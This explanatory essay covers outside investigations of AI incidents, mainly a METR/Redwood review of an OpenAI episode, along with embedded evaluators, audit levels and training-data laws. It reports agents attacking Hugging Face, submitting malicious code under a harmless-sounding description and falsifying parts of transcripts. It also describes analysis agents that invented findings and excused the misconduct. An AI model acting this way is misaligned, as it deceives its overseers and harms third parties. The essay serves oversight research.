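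The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the team had to reconstruct the order of events. It used the places where an agent had seen the clock, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, step 110 would get 14:05. To test the method, the team hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test probably overstates the method's accuracy in stretches where an agent rarely saw a clock.

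### Checking for missing transcripts

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to transcripts it had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the supplied transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

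OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, using a simpler rule. It took the runs of the two models in the relevant week that contained the message board's address. The team drew another 100 random messages and had an AI agent search exhaustively for the moment at which each one was written. The agent found the exact action for 93. It attributed six more to agents in the set from clues such as the name and content, without finding the action. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its figures must be slightly wrong.)

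Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. This is reasonable, because if the true share were only 95%, a random sample of 100 messages would include 99 or more from the agents about 4% of the time. The team estimates that it could read a little over 90% of the activity, because some transcripts end early or have gaps where an agent's working environment was reset.

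Like spot checks of training records, the tracing works only if the items outside the log are intact. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The team thinks it unlikely that agents deleted messages but can't rule it out. Agents also communicated through other channels, though the team believes these carried a small minority of the messages.

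After the second visit, the team was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. Once it had nearly all the transcripts, it could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them and reconstruct several large joint projects. It also discovered that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts. An investigator who had accepted the first 285 transcripts as complete would have published a much less detailed account.

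### Relying on AI agents to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits and raised the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one scan of all 1,300 would have taken about two hours and 40 minutes at the original limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. The team ran 12 kinds of scan over the full set, which would have been difficult in a two-day visit at the original limit.

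The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left out a large part of the data when drawing a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to see events from the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

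GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but aren't confident they would have noticed. They think a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though nobody could have read the material in six days. A model from another developer could also have read the material. It would not have been involved in the incident, though it might have missed some of the same things.

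### How independent was it?

Some readers objected that the team was too small, that its questions were too narrow and that it couldn't access the main model. They also objected to OpenAI's control over the text. The team could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though the team's private version had more than 100, and removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. The critics' most serious point was that future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Some would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate air crashes without an invitation from the airline.

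The investigators reply that OpenAI was very forthcoming, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when they found gaps. METR accepted the credits but no payment. The investigators say that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark.

They also acknowledge that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they were aware that a difficult experience might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their substantive claims. The admission is a good reason to give more weight to the report's counts and methods than to its praise for OpenAI.

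METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular RL runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

| What METR proposed | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
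| Complete transcripts or environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Analysis of the root cause in training | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the August report did that. Investigating the root cause would also require the training records.

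### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually arrived too late. Until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such a test would not have caught the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of it. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing a model. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports its case.

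Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment in September 2026. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

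On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, which was to give evaluators the same level of access as employees. Goodfire's inclusion is relevant to training lineage because the company has already traced unwanted behaviour to preference data in an open model. It could try the same at OpenAI if its agreement lets it see the data.

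Anthropic gives training information as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. METR's staff may therefore see training records that the public can't, but they may be unable to report what they find, as METR's recent publications show.

| Investigation | Evidence | Developer's control over the text | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
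| OpenAI incident (August) | About 1,300 transcripts | Could redact non-public information | Some training details and most verbatim reasoning |
| Anthropic's risk report on misalignment (October) | The internal risk report only | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic (November) | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

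The October review had the strictest formal terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. They had seen only one document, so Anthropic had less to protect. METR saw far more material for the November study but could publish less of it. A report may therefore have no redactions simply because the investigator saw nothing sensitive.

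METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is fairly open about its redactions. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The report also lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have no way to choose between them.

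The evaluators have been willing to disagree with the companies that give them access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also reported in October that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

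Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trustworthy evaluators are enough. Scientists have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't simply certify that a company passed. Cotra wants other researchers to see the evidence and argue about it. The Duke cancer case supports this view, because outsiders couldn't see that the confidential review had left out known errors until Baggerly and Coombes obtained a copy.

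### What outsiders can learn without the training data

AISI had no access to Anthropic's training data when it studied an incident from its own evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, but it had the prompts and transcripts and could still run the model. This let Järviniemi and colleagues test the simplest explanation, that the model attacked only because it thought its target was simulated. Their replays provided evidence against that explanation.

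The METR and Redwood team had far more transcripts than AISI but couldn't run the main model. The team could describe how the agents justified their actions, but couldn't test whether those justifications affected their actions. Neither team could say which part of the training was responsible for the agents' behavior.

A developer could help outside investigators narrow down the cause of a behaviour without showing them any training data. If AISI could run the same replay on a dozen saved checkpoints, it might find that the behaviour first appeared during RL, or that it was already present after fine-tuning. The developer would have to host the old checkpoints and say which training stage each came from. The investigators would then know which records to ask for.

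### Levels of assurance

How much access an auditor needs depends on how sure they have to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited assessments to continuous verification that would withstand deliberate deception. It recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

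An auditor can do useful work at level 1 without lineage records, for example by testing a released model and reading the company's documents. Lineage matters more at level 2, where the auditor relies less on the company's word. Suppose a company says it removed a faulty set of RL tasks before training its next model. The auditor could interview the staff responsible, but would need the list of tasks used in each run to check what they said.

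At levels 3 and 4, the auditor also has to consider whether the company has falsified or withheld records. These audits would need lineage that someone outside the company can test for completeness, along with cryptographic and hardware checks that are still too slow or too limited for frontier training. The August investigation had unusually detailed transcripts, but it was closest to level 1 because it was short and OpenAI assembled the datasets. The tracing test was a step towards a stronger audit, because it gave the team evidence of completeness that didn't depend on OpenAI's word.

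### Objections to opening the records

Developers most want to protect their training methods. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But an investigator can often answer a question without giving away the method. OpenAI published the share of datasets in which its Nerdy reward favoured goblins, and no competitor could rebuild the reward from that percentage. If a secret technique is itself the cause of the behaviour, explaining the behaviour would reveal the method, so the full explanation could go only to assessors or regulators bound to confidentiality.

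Training data may also contain personal information, including users' conversations. Biologists faced a similar problem with human genetic data, which can identify a donor even without a name. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps such data in a controlled-access archive called dbGaP. Researchers apply with a description of their project, and their institution has to support the application. A committee then checks that the project fits what the donors consented to. Approved users promise not to try to identify anyone.

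A public body holds the original tumour reads in The Cancer Genome Atlas and decides who can use them, so Gihawi and colleagues could recount the microbes in them without permission from the team whose paper they doubted. Embedded evaluators at AI companies, however, need permission from the company they are examining.

Summaries can leak personal information too. In 2008, geneticists showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could tell from a study's published averages whether that person had taken part. NIH restricted access to such averages for about ten years before reopening most of them. Some newer archives don't let researchers download the data. Researchers run their analysis on the archive's computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. An AI developer could run an auditor's search program the same way and release only counts and approved excerpts.

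A developer may fear that its records will help copyright holders sue it. Courts can order an inspection anyway, as happened in *The New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI gave the plaintiffs two virtual machines to search its training data for their articles. In November, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased their work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure and file names. Without these, the lawyers said, they couldn't use the recovered files to determine where OpenAI had used the articles to build its models. They said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI disputed their account and blamed a change the plaintiffs had requested.

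The lawyers needed an article's place in the lineage as well as its text. An auditor working on a developer's machines should also keep a copy of the search results where the developer can't alter it, though the developer may want to check it for secrets first. US law bars parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. To limit legal exposure, legislators could give AI safety audits similar protection, while leaving copyright holders free to seek the underlying records through the courts.

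Security is a more practical objection. Every outsider with a copy of the data or weights is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's premises and equipment reduces the risk, but the developer then controls the investigators' tools and files. After the first visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had to wait for the company to send them their own unfinished draft.

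The last objection is that nobody can read trillions of tokens, and that the August investigation needed $400,000 of computing for far less text. But much of that money went on interpreting what agents did over very long runs. Finding a phrase in training data costs far less once someone has built an index like OLMoTrace's. Rollouts are harder to search because identifying cheating or deception requires another model's judgement, so an investigator would first have to narrow the search by task, date or score.

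### What the law requires

Before these laws took effect, developers could disclose as little about their data as they liked. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 on whether it disclosed how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. The report supports the score with a sentence that lists public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers.

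The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Since 2 August 2025 it has required anyone placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. In the official template, companies list the main public datasets, the kinds of private, user and synthetic data, and the most heavily crawled websites. Large companies have to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. A publisher can use the summary to check whether a site was an important source, but not whether a particular article was kept after filtering.

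The Act also requires developers to write technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe the training process, the "type and provenance" of the data, and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it. Most open-source models are exempt from this requirement. The documentation could include much of a good lineage record, but the Act requires a description of the data rather than the data itself, and doesn't specifically require developers to keep RL rollouts or intermediate checkpoints. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

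Under the Act, the European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model and its source code. This is closer to the accident investigator OpenAI's critics had in mind, because the company doesn't choose whether to take part.

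California has two relevant laws, both in effect since 1 January 2026. Its training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used. The summary must cover, among other things, the data's sources or owners, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, how the developer processed it, and when the developer first used it. General descriptions and approximate sizes are enough. In December 2025, the AI company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

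California's frontier-model law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a frontier model, a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not give outside investigators a right to see training records. A company could meet the reporting requirement by accurately describing an incident without explaining how training had contributed to it.

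Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. The newsletter *Transformer* described three main proposals that month, all of which would set up government evaluations of frontier models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
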